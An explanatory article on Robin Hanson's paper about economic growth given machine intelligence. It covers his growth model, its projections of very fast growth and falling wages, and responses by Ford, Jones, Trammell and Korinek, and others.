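# Robin Hanson's "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence": Fast Growth, Falling Wages and the Alternative to Foom

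## The question Hanson asked and the model he built

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* is a working paper, first circulated in 1998, about what would happen to output, wages and population if machines could do the work that people do. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. By "machine intelligence" he means any machine that can do human labor, whether a programmed artificial intelligence or an emulation. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain that can do whatever that brain can do. In the 1990s he called emulations "uploads". He added such machines to a standard model of economic growth, changing the model as little as he could, and worked out the consequences.

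Hanson concluded that the world economy would grow far faster than it does now, perhaps ten or more times as fast. Human wages would rise for a long time and then fall about as fast as computer prices, unless people kept paying extra for services that only humans can provide. The population of machine workers would grow faster than output, so each of them would have less and less to consume. These results follow because machine labor gets cheaper at the pace of computer prices and its supply can grow as fast as buyers want, whereas the human population grows slowly however badly employers need workers.

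Human incomes need not fall when wages do. An early reader, Mike Lorrey, took the paper to predict "poverty for all". Hanson replied on 2 October 1998 that he hadn't said so, and that his results were consistent both with humans getting all the consumption and with humans getting no more per head than the machines do.

### Publication

Hanson announced the paper, then titled *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on 30 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. He had finished his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology that year and held a health policy fellowship at the University of California, Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later debate Hanson on whether a single AI system could outgrow the rest of the world, replied within a day. He set aside what he called his "personal objections"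 and recommended Mark Gubrud's writing on nanotechnology and international security, which he thought rested on much the same assumptions as Hanson's paper.

The surviving text is probably a revision. In it, Hanson thanks Doug Bailey, a list member who asked in early October 1998 whether a different family of growth models would suit the subject better. Hanson agreed on 5 October that it would be interesting to try the simplest model of that family, and the paper includes a short experiment with such a model. The abstract is also longer than the one he posted in September, and in it he stresses that the estimates are conservative.

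Writers disagree about the paper's date. Hanson's list of publications and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* date it to 1998, while Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists it as a 2001 report, and many later authors also give 2001. The paper is undated, but it gives Hanson's Berkeley address, and he left Berkeley for George Mason in 1999, so 1998 is more likely. No journal published it. Hanson lists it under "other", apart from his peer-reviewed and edited work, and counted 69 citations to it by April 2022. In May 2014, the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones wrote in the *American Economic Review* that growth rates could rise steeply if computers and robots replaced labor. Hanson commented in *Robot Econ in AER*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the idea was not new but had apparently become "more respectable".

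### Complements and substitutes

Hanson opens with David Ricardo, who recognized in the 1821 edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that machines able to substitute directly for labor could dramatically affect wages and population. John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief later forecast that machines would take over most human work. Yet for most of the time since Ricardo, new machinery seems to have raised the demand for skilled labor, and the standard view among economists in the 1990s was that this would continue. Hanson wanted one model that could explain that record and still allow for the effects Ricardo described.

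Hanson needed to distinguish between complements and substitutes. A machine complements labor when it makes human work more valuable, and substitutes for labor when it does that work instead. The same line of technology can do first one and then the other. For example, carriages made horses more useful in transport, and then cars replaced them. Hanson credits this example to computer and robotics researchers, particularly Nils Nilsson.

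Both effects can operate at once, because an economy's many jobs depend on one another. Hanson illustrated this with the mass-produced automobile in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. Machines did much of the assembly, which made good design worth more because each design was used for many more cars. Designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. Whether machines raise or lower wages overall therefore depends on which effect is larger, and Hanson argues that the balance can shift as computers get cheaper.

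An input is "more valuable" here if it has a higher marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of it with the other inputs held fixed. If employers compete for workers, they will bid the wage up to the marginal product of labor and no further.

### The simplest model

Hanson starts from the Solow–Swan model, the standard account of growth in which output depends on labor, capital and the state of technology. His first equation says how much the economy produces:

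Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

- Y is output, the rate at which the economy produces goods and services of every kind.
- A is the general level of technology. A higher A means more output from the same inputs.
- L is labor.
- M is ordinary computer capital, the computers that help people work without being able to replace them.
- K is all other capital, such as factories and roads, together with education and training.

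The exponents α, β and γ are the product shares, and each measures how strongly output responds to its input. In his numerical example, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Doubling labor then raises output by about 19 percent, and doubling the number of ordinary computers raises it by 1.4 percent.

Hanson gives computer capital its own variable, M, because computer hardware had long been getting cheaper much faster than other goods. He sorts capital by this price trend alone, so software belongs in M if its price falls the way hardware prices do, and in K if it does not.

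Because the inputs multiply each other, more of one makes the others more productive. The marginal product of labor in this equation, which Hanson writes Y_L, is αY/L. Add computers and Y rises while L stays where it was, so the wage rises in the same proportion as output. That is complementarity. (The marginal products of the two kinds of capital have the same form, βY/K and γY/M. The paper prints α in place of γ in the last of these, evidently a slip, since the later equations use γ.)

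Machine intelligence enters through labor:

L = H + U

H is human labor and U is the labor of machines intelligent enough to replace it. Adding the two treats a unit of machine labor as exactly as good as a unit of human labor in any job, so there is no work that only people can do. If machine workers equal in number to the human workforce appeared while everything else stayed fixed, labor would double and output would rise by 19 percent, but αY/L would fall by about 40 percent because output would be spread over twice as many workers. U therefore substitutes for people, while M complements them. Hanson relaxes this all-or-nothing assumption in two later versions of the model, in which computers take over a range of jobs one after another.

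The third equation says where output goes:

Y = C + K' + P(M' + U')

C is consumption. The prime marks a rate of change over time, so K', M' and U' are the amounts of ordinary capital, ordinary computers and machine workers that the economy adds each year. P is the price of a computer, meaning how much output it takes to make one. A machine worker has the same price, which falls over time. A unit of ordinary capital always costs one unit of output.

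This setup has no moment of invention. Machine workers are always possible in the model, but they are too expensive at first and become affordable as P falls. Hanson defends this by arguing that computers improve gradually and are used more widely as they do the same tasks more cheaply. It is still a strong simplification, because in 1998 nobody could have bought a machine able to do every human job at any price.

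### When investors buy a machine worker

The last step is to work out how much of each kind of capital people will buy. Hanson assumes that investors take every chance to earn more than the going interest rate, I, until none are left. A unit of ordinary capital costs one unit of output and keeps its value, so its yearly marginal product, Y_K, settles at I.

Computers lose value as newer ones get cheaper, and the rule has to allow for that. Imagine an investor who buys one more computer today at price P and gives it up a short time later. Over that time the investor forgoes interest of I × P a year on the money, and also bears the fall in the computer's price. The purchase breaks even only if the computer's earnings cover both:

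Y_M = (I − ln'P)P

Y_M is the marginal product of a computer. The term ln'P is the proportional growth rate of the price, P'/P. When the price falls, this rate is negative, so subtracting it increases what the computer must earn.

Hanson's example has computer prices halving every two years, which makes ln'P about −0.35 a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, chosen here only for illustration, a computer that costs $1,000 must earn at a rate of about $397 a year, of which $50 is interest and $347 makes up for the loss in value. Rapid progress in computing thus makes computers less attractive to buy at any given price because, as Hanson notes, investors would rather wait for prices to fall further.

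The same rule governs machine workers, since they cost the same as ordinary computers. A machine worker earns the marginal product of labor, which is the human wage. While Y_L is below Y_M, a computer earns more as an ordinary computer than as a worker, so nobody buys machine workers and U is zero. During this period wages are αY/H, proportional to output per person, and rise as the economy grows, while the amount a computer must earn falls with P. Eventually the two are equal, and investors start buying machine workers. With the figures above and a wage of $40,000 a year, this happens when a machine worker costs about $101,000. Investors who ignored future price cuts would have bought at $800,000, about six years sooner.

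From then on, investors put money into both kinds of computer and keep their returns equal, so Y_L = Y_M. Both the jump in growth and the fall in wages follow from this equality, which ties the human wage to the price of a computer.

The machine's earnings must go to whoever paid for it, which led Joe Jenkins to ask on the mailing list why Hanson had assumed slavery for sentient beings. Hanson replied on 1 October 1998 that he had not assumed it and that his results did not depend on it. In the paper, investors may own the machines outright, or the machines may be free agents who work off the debt for their own creation. The equations are the same either way, although the machines' lives would differ.

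### What the model takes as given

Hanson treats technology as exogenous, which means that it improves at a rate set outside the model, regardless of what the economy does. A, P and the human population all follow paths set this way. People do not have more or fewer children as wages change, and in the basic version they do not change their working hours either. The alternative is endogenous technology, which improves faster when the economy produces or invests more. When Bailey asked about this choice, Hanson replied that endogenous models make it easier to get large changes in growth, and that economists agree less about how to build them. He chose exogenous growth "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications".

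Hanson also assumes diminishing returns to all inputs taken together, so α + β + γ is less than one. In his example the exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling labor, computers and other capital all at once raises output by only 71 percent. Without some such limit, growth in the model could accelerate forever, and he wanted steady growth rates that he could compare before and after machine labor arrives. If the exponents summed to one, each would equal the fraction of output paid to its input. Because they sum to less, paying every input its marginal product leaves part of output unassigned, 23 percent in this example, and each exponent is only a lower bound on the fraction its input receives.

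Hanson singles out these two assumptions as probably making him underestimate the effects of machine intelligence. A richer economy would plausibly improve its technology faster, and growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. He also describes his choice of numbers as conservative.

He makes no such claim for his other assumptions. The interest rate stays constant as long as growth is steady, which holds if, for example, investors each consume a fixed fraction of output and weigh present against future consumption in the same way. It can still be higher in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. The model also assumes that capital never wears out. Allowing for a constant rate of wear would only mean adding that rate to the interest rate in the investment rule. If machine workers wore out at 10 percent a year, the purchase price in the example above would drop from $101,000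 to about $81,000, and investors would wait about eight months longer. The required earnings would still fall at the same pace.

It is harder to excuse the model's assumption that new capital of every kind, including machine workers, is ready to use as soon as someone pays for it. Real factories take years to build, and that delay matters much more in an economy that doubles in months than in one that doubles every sixteen years. Ignoring the delay can only make the switch to machine labor look faster. Hanson also concedes that he has not considered new kinds of jobs, which people might move into as machines take the old ones.

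## How machine labor multiplies the growth rate

Machine workers free the supply of labor from the slow growth of the human population. To see what this does to output, start from the fact that output grows as fast as technology plus the growth of each input, weighted by its product share. In steady growth the inputs behave as follows:

- Ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Its yearly return, βY/K, stays equal to the interest rate, so K has to rise in step with Y.
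- Ordinary computers grow faster than output. The earnings that investors require from a computer fall with its price, so the number of computers grows at ln'Y − ln'P. Because the price is falling, ln'P is negative, and subtracting it adds to growth.
- Labor grows only as fast as the human population, ln'H, while people do all the work. Once investors buy machine workers too, labor also grows at ln'Y − ln'P.

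Collecting the terms gives the growth equation in Hanson's paper:

ln'Y = (ln'A + α̃ ln'H − γ̃ ln'P) / (1 − β − γ̃)

Here α̃ is the product share of labor that only humans supply, and γ̃ is the product share of everything whose price falls with computer prices. Before machine intelligence, α̃ equals α and γ̃ equals γ. Afterward, α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ, because labor's whole share has moved from people to computers.

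That move speeds up growth by raising the numerator of the fraction and shrinking the denominator. In the numerator, labor's share used to multiply the slow growth of the human population, and now it multiplies the fast fall in computer prices. The denominator reflects reinvestment. Extra output pays for more capital and computers, which raise output again, and the more of the economy's inputs people can buy this way, the smaller the denominator gets.

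### Hanson's example

With the product shares and computer prices used so far, α is 0.25, β is 0.5, γ is 0.02 and ln'P is −0.3466. Hanson also has the human population grow 1.5 percent a year and general technology improve 1 percent a year. Without machine workers the growth rate is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.3466) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3% a year,

and output doubles in 16 years. With machine workers it is

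(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.3466) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45% a year,

and output doubles in 18 months. The 45 percent is an instantaneous rate, like a continuously compounded interest rate. Over a full year, output would rise by 57 percent.

The numerator grows fivefold and the denominator falls by slightly more than half, so growth becomes about ten times faster. Most of the effect therefore comes from falling computer prices. If computer prices stayed constant, growth would rise only from 2.9 percent before machine labor to 4.3 percent after it. If prices halved every four years instead of every two, growth with machine labor would be 25 percent.

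The result is just as sensitive to the product shares. When Hanson raises all three by 20 percent and lowers the growth of general technology so that the economy still starts from its familiar growth rate, the new doubling time is under six months. The exponents then sum to 0.92, which leaves a denominator of less than 0.08, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the numerator. If the shares were raised by 30 percent instead, they would sum to just over one, and the equation would not give a steady growth rate.

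### Learning by doing

Hanson tried one version in which technology is endogenous. General technology improves with the total output the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ, and computers get cheaper with the total number of computers so far, raised to a power ψ. Economists call this learning by doing. The growth equation becomes

ln'Y = α̃ ln'H / (1 − β − φ − γ̃ / (1 − ψ))

To reproduce 16-year doubling before machine labor, Hanson sets φ at 0.23 and ψ at 0.89. ψ matters most, because dividing γ̃ by 0.11 multiplies it by nine. Cutting α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241, which gives machines less than 4 percent of labor's share, reduces the doubling time to 13 months. (The rounded values he prints give nearly 15 months, because the denominator is so close to zero that even rounding matters.) In the exogenous version, the same change only reduces the doubling time to 14 years. When α̃ reaches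 0.24, the denominator is negative, so no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating.

It is difficult to believe these values literally. Computers have probably taken over that much human work since 1998, and no such explosion followed.

### Later models of explosive growth

Growth theorists have since reached similar conclusions by other routes. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in September 2025, follow Hanson in the way they treat natural resources. They add a factor that nobody can produce more of, which they call land, and let it combine with the other inputs as in Hanson's production equation. Steady growth is then

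g_Y = g_A / (1 − ᾱ)

where g_Y is the growth of output, g_A is the growth of technology and ᾱ is the combined share of the inputs that people can accumulate. With a fixed human population, capital is the only such input before automation, at about 33 percent. After full automation, machines do the work too and ᾱ rises to 95 percent if land's share is 5 percent. Technology growth of 1 percent a year then yields output growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent, a more than tenfold increase.

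In this calculation, reinvestment alone drives growth, so the machines never have to get cheaper. Reinvestment adds less growth in Hanson's example because his exponents leave 23 percent of output unassigned, which slows growth as much as a 23 percent land share would. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5 percent. By that standard, Hanson's assumption about diminishing returns is cautious, which partly makes up for his dependence on ever cheaper computers.

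Land would be a greater obstacle if production needed some scarce natural resource in nearly fixed proportion, because its limited supply would eventually stop growth however many machines there were. Trammell and Korinek accept this but doubt that it will matter soon, partly because people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground.

Both calculations take the pace of technology as given. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, starts from theories in which technology responds to the economy. For most of history, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI that replaces labor could restore it, since higher output would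 again lead to more workers, including researchers. Davidson thinks explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report his probability as 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. They also cite Hanson's growth rate as 40 percent, but his paper gives 45 percent. Their review describes three ways AI workers could cause explosive growth.

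Growth in Davidson's loop accelerates without limit if the exponent on everything people can accumulate plus a measure of the returns to research exceeds one. Erdil and Besiroglu set that measure at 0.32, based on estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so an exponent above 0.68 is enough. Hanson's exponent is 0.77 once machines do the work, so the diminishing returns in his model would not prevent an explosion if technology responded to investment in this way.

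Their next route needs no technological progress. If inputs have constant returns and the economy invests part of its output in AI workers, growth passes 30 percent a year when those workers are cheap enough. They calculate that an AI worker as productive as an average American one would cost about $15,000, based on hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output would grow by more than 30 percent a year, and many Western countries have saved that much. The calculation makes the large assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

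The last route is a temporary burst of growth. If automation doubles output over five years, the economy grows 15 percent a year during that period. If the doubling takes two years, the economy grows 41 percent a year. Growth may slow down again afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against more confidence, partly because the calculation applies growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Besiroglu debated this problem with the economist Matt Clancy in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. Simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may cause large errors in an unprecedented economy. Besiroglu answered that growth has sped up before and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries were copying existing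 technology, so their record is better evidence of how fast an economy can build than of how fast the world as a whole can advance.

### Weak links

The most serious challenge to the growth result is to its assumption about how jobs combine. In the version of his model with many types of job, Hanson adds up the logarithms of what each job contributes, which gives the jobs an elasticity of substitution of one. This elasticity measures how well more of one job's output makes up for less of another's. At a value of one, unlimited output from any single job would make total output unlimited too.

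Many economists think the true value is lower. Some tasks are then weak links, which are hard to automate and hard to do without. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output as

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y_i is the output of task i and σ, the elasticity, is below one. Even if every task but one had infinite output, Y would only equal the output of the remaining task.

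The table shows total output, as a multiple of its starting level, if some share of equally important tasks becomes free and unlimited while the resources going into the others stay the same.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no limit | 2 | 1.19 |
| 90% | no limit | 10 | 1.78 |
| 99% | no limit | 100 | 3.16 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

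With an elasticity of one half, making half of all tasks free only doubles output. If the workers from those tasks moved to the remaining tasks and were equally good at them, output would double again but remain finite.

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, makes the case for a general audience in the Summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. In one of his illustrations, replacing all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by just 19 percent. The journal's managing editor highlighted this figure in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The figure matches the first row of the table at an elasticity of 0.2.

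The evidence for such a low value is less clear than the arithmetic. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Hanson's equation is also consistent with this, since with γ at 0.02, having 100 million times as many computers raises output by about 45 percent if everything else stays fixed. Statistical estimates are more direct evidence. Jones and Tonetti cite one by Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.4 to 0.5. But that estimate is for capital that still needs people to work with it, which machine intelligence by definition does not.

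Jones and Tonetti also measured how much automation has contributed to growth. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, an approach they call heroic, and combined the answers with official data on US industries. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers did at the same kinds of task. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

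Their projections depend on which part of that record continues. If AI extends the pattern of the private economy as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. In an earlier model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks also held growth down, but growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, suggested in 2025 that bottlenecks could limit growth even when AI automates research.

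Hanson's simplest model is in the last row of the table, where the elasticity no longer matters. Machine workers can do every human job, so slow-growing human labor doesn't hold back any task. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this reply to Charles Jones. The slow growth in Jones's model comes mainly from the low elasticity rather than the pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that firms have strong reason to direct their research at the tasks holding them back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas help all tasks alike.

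The reply is sound, but it defends less of Hanson's example than it seems to. In the example, machine workers get cheaper every year but factories do not. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and factories is also below one, cheap machine labor soon becomes plentiful and the supply of factories limits output. Further falls in computer prices would then add less and less to growth, which, with Hanson's other numbers, would drift back toward the 4.3 percent of the constant-price case. Growth would stay fast only if factories also got cheaper or returns diminished less than he assumed.

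Jobs that only humans can do raise a similar difficulty. Hanson assumes that such jobs keep a product share of 0.05, perhaps because some customers insist on human service, and finds that output doubles in 27 months instead of 18. The slowdown is this mild because the share stays at 0.05. With a lower elasticity of substitution, the share would rise as everything else became abundant, and growth would slow toward the pace that the remaining human work allowed.

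Partial automation can have large effects in some models. In GATE, a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year with 50 to 70 percent automated. Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration does not produce such fast growth, so the results depend heavily on parameters that past data only loosely constrain.

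### When fast growth might come

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in that time. They are optimistic about AI's capabilities and doubt only that these will raise output so quickly. They recommend thinking about the level of output before its growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold has grown 16.6 percent a year. At Hanson's rate, an economy would grow about 860-fold over the same period.

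This is a claim about timing, and Moll and Imas grant that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can produce explosive growth. Hanson worked out what would happen if machines became cheap enough to do nearly all human work, but his equation does not give a date for that. Slow growth through 2040 would therefore not refute him if people were still doing much of the work, although it would count against anyone who expected his conditions to hold by then.

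Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth will arrive soon only if five conditions all hold. Automation must be fast and economy-wide, people must keep spending heavily on what machines produce, firms must have buyers and a reason to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must speed up technology by automating research. Hanson's model assumes the first three and leaves out cyberattacks. It does not need AI to automate research, because it assumes general technology keeps improving at 1 percent a year, but it does need computer prices to keep falling.

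Moll has backed his view with money in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen that US output per person will not rise by 15 percent or more within a single year by the end of 2033. Those odds are fair if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. Experts more widely disagree in a similar way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the disagreement comes mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

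Hanson estimated how quickly machines might spread once they were competitive. He supposed that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years, if computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year. He had no data to support the factor of three. If the advantage were a thousand times as large at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, and output per person grew at its old rate of 2.8 percent a year, the same shift would take about 21 years.

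## Why wages fall in the model, and when they would not

In the simplest model, wages rise with output per person until investors start buying machine workers, and after that wages fall with computer prices. Hanson also worked out a version in which machines take over one kind of job after another, which better explains how wages can rise for a long time during automation and still end up falling.

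### Jobs change hands one at a time

Hanson's model arranges all types of job on a line from 0 to 1, in increasing order of people's advantage over computers. He writes the advantage in job θ as a(θ), so if a(θ) is 5, one person gets as much done in that job as five computers. Employers use a computer wherever this advantage is smaller than the ratio of the human wage to the cost of renting a computer. Computers therefore do all the jobs below some border b and people do the rest. The border moves up as computers get cheaper.

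The wage then satisfies two equations at once:

wage = ρ(1 − b)Y/H

wage = a(b) × R

Here ρ is the combined product share of all jobs, whether people or computers do them, and R is the yearly cost of renting a computer. As before, Y is output and H is human labor.

In the first equation, people share the part of output that pays for the jobs they still do. Cheaper computers raise output, which raises pay in every remaining human job, but they also reduce the number of those jobs. Wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than 1 − b shrinks. This gets harder as automation spreads, because each further step removes a larger share of the jobs people have left. When automation spreads from 10 to 20 percent of job types, people lose 11 percent of the jobs they had, but when it spreads from 80 to 90 percent, they lose half.

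Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing a quarter of job types to doing three quarters in four years. He doesn't give the change in wages, but it follows from his equations. Output per person rises 2.25-fold while the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was, so wages fall by a quarter. The second equation gives the same answer, because the human advantage at the border triples while the cost of renting a computer falls to a quarter. If the human advantage rises at a steady rate along the line, wages are nearly flat at the start of the four years and are falling about 15 percent a year by the end.

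After that, wages depend on the hardest jobs. If the human advantage has an upper limit, a(b) eventually stops rising and wages fall with the cost of computers. If it has no limit and rises fast enough toward the end of the line, wages can keep rising, because people move into jobs where their advantage is larger and larger. Hanson mentions this possibility but gives no evidence about which case describes the real economy.

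### The ceiling

Once a machine can do everything a person can, no employer will pay a person more than it costs to rent the machine. By the investment rule, that cost is (I − ln'P)P, where I is the interest rate and P is the machine's price. If one person can do the work of three machines in some job, the wage ceiling for that job is three times the rental cost, but it falls at the same rate.

Take a machine worker that costs $100,000, with prices halving every two years. Interest rates would be high in an economy that grows 45 percent a year, because people who expect to be much richer soon will only save for a large return. Under one common assumption about preferences, logarithmic utility, the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption plus the rate at which people discount the future. If they discount it by 5 percent a year, the interest rate is 50 percent, and the ceiling is

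(0.50 + 0.347) × $100,000 = $84,700 a year.

Two years later the machine costs $50,000 and the wage ceiling is $42,300. After ten years the ceiling is about $2,650. Hanson accepts that wages could fall below what people need to survive, if machines cost less to sustain than people do.

The example also shows why Hanson's constant interest rate matters. At 5 percent interest, the ceiling for the same machine would be only $39,700. The higher interest rate that comes with faster growth therefore raises the ceiling, but only once, which delays the fall in wages by about two years. To hold the ceiling at $84,700 while machine prices kept halving, the interest rate would have to reach 135 percent after two years and 304 percent after four. Interest rates could not keep rising like this under steady growth, but they might if growth accelerated.

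Wages fall this far because the supply of workers grows so quickly. In Hanson's numerical example, the number of machine workers grows about 80 percent a year, with 45 points coming from output growth and 35 from falling prices. The number of machine workers doubles in about ten months and output doubles in 18, so output per worker halves every two years. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth keeps wages near subsistence.

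### Who owns the machines

People who own capital can grow richer even as wages fall. Over ten years, the income of someone who always owned the same fraction of the world's capital would grow about 90-fold, or 45 percent a year, while someone who lived on wages alone would lose 97 percent of their income. In a variation of the model where people choose their hours, Hanson finds that they work less once wages are negligible, though they may still work for the sake of working.

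Martin Ford, a software executive, thought falling wages would stop the growth. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009), he argued that workers are also consumers, so spending would collapse if wages did. Investment could not fill the gap, because businesses invest to serve future customers. Income from capital could not fill it either, because shares and other assets are only worth something if businesses have customers. Ford thought Hanson was assuming an asset bubble that somehow supports itself.

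Hanson answered in *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, on Overcoming Bias, that if labor and capital are the only owned inputs, any share of income that labor loses goes to capital. Capital owners can spend that income, and producers can make what the rich want instead of goods for the mass market. He suggested ignoring asset prices and imagining that firms rent their capital and pay its marginal product. He granted that extreme inequality might be wrong and might threaten political stability.

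Ford's rejoinder, *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong about "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence"* (2009), takes up the four-year example. He argued that as unemployment passed 15 and then 20 percent, frightened consumers would stop spending and homeowners who expected to lose their jobs would stop paying their mortgages, and he asked how the financial system would survive. Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed out that production had just fallen in the financial crisis.

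Hanson is right about the long run. All output is somebody's income, so a shift from wages to profits does not by itself leave too little income to buy what the economy produces. Ford's argument is stronger for the transition. Hanson's model assumes that everything produced finds a buyer, so it cannot represent a slump caused by weak spending and is not evidence against one.

The model also requires a lot of saving, and Hanson's investors always save enough. At 50 percent interest, his equations imply that new capital absorbs about 70 percent of output, compared with about 25 percent before machine labor, when the same preferences give an interest rate of about 9 percent. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study where such savings could come from. Workers' savings help pay for the machines that replace them, so fast automation can reduce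 the savings that fund it. Automation becomes self-sustaining, which they call breakaway, once savings from the income of capital and machine labor cover the whole cost of continuing it.

Hanson's answer to Ford leaves open which humans own the capital. The model doesn't distinguish rich humans from poor ones, and "humans" could keep a constant fraction of capital even if a few thousand families held all of that fraction. Someone with no assets would gain nothing from high returns. Ford proposed taxing the gains and paying most of the population a supplementary income. Similar ideas are now part of mainstream policy discussion. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers changes to the taxation and ownership of capital. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that basic income, sovereign wealth models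 and equity sharing might be needed if AI causes unprecedented unemployment.

### Jobs reserved for people

People without capital could still do well if customers insisted on human service, perhaps for the status it carries. If such jobs keep the 0.05 share of output that Hanson gives them, the wage is 0.05 × Y/H, so it rises in proportion to output per person. With output doubling every 27 months, wages grow about 30 percent a year.

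Wages would start from a low base, however. Human labor's product share was 0.25 before, so for the same output per person, the wage is a fifth of what it would have been. At these growth rates, output per person takes about five and a half years to grow fivefold and make up the loss.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these jobs "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Trammell and Korinek observe that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, although motor vehicles and motorboats replaced them in most uses. They add that economic theory cannot predict what old-fashioned human services will be worth.

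Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more skeptical. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he asks whether parents would deny a sick child much better medical care because a machine provided it. He assumes that enough extra computing can make up for any lack of human touch. Wages in these jobs then have a ceiling too, because customers would switch to the machine above some price. Hanson's exception holds only if customers keep spending a fixed share of their budgets on human service, however good and cheap the alternative becomes.

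### When the ceiling stops falling

Restrepo's main result is close to Hanson's. When computers can do all work and computing power keeps growing, the most a person can earn is the value of the computing needed to replace them. Labor's share of income goes to zero, but wages settle at a positive level that is, on average, higher than before such machines existed.

The difference lies in how much each unit of computing earns as computers multiply. Restrepo assumes constant returns, and in the long run output grows in proportion to computing power, so each unit keeps earning the same amount. In Hanson's model, each computer earns less as computers become more plentiful relative to everything else. In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income vanishes only because computing power grows so much. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all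 the computers the economy might eventually have.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. They compare robots to immigrants. Under constant returns to scale, immigrants with exactly the same skills as existing workers leave wages unchanged once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average, although some lose.

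Scarce land makes the outcome less favorable for wages, because more workers have to share it. Suppose all technical progress makes machines more productive and none makes people more productive. If land's share of output is 5 percent, wages rise under their formula when the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. If land's share were 23 percent, the part of output that Hanson's exponents leave unassigned, the elasticity would have to be below about 4.3. Hanson's machine workers are perfect substitutes for people, so the elasticity is infinite and wages fall in both cases.

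The direction of technical change decides the matter when machines are perfect substitutes and returns are constant. Trammell and Korinek show that wages then grow at

g_A − α g_θ

where g_A is the growth of general technology, g_θ is how fast robots become cheaper to build, and α here is the product share of equipment other than robots. If robots don't get cheaper, general progress raises wages. With Hanson's rates of 1 percent and 35 percent, and an equipment share of one half, wages fall about 16 percent a year. Keeping them from falling would take general progress of more than 17 percent a year.

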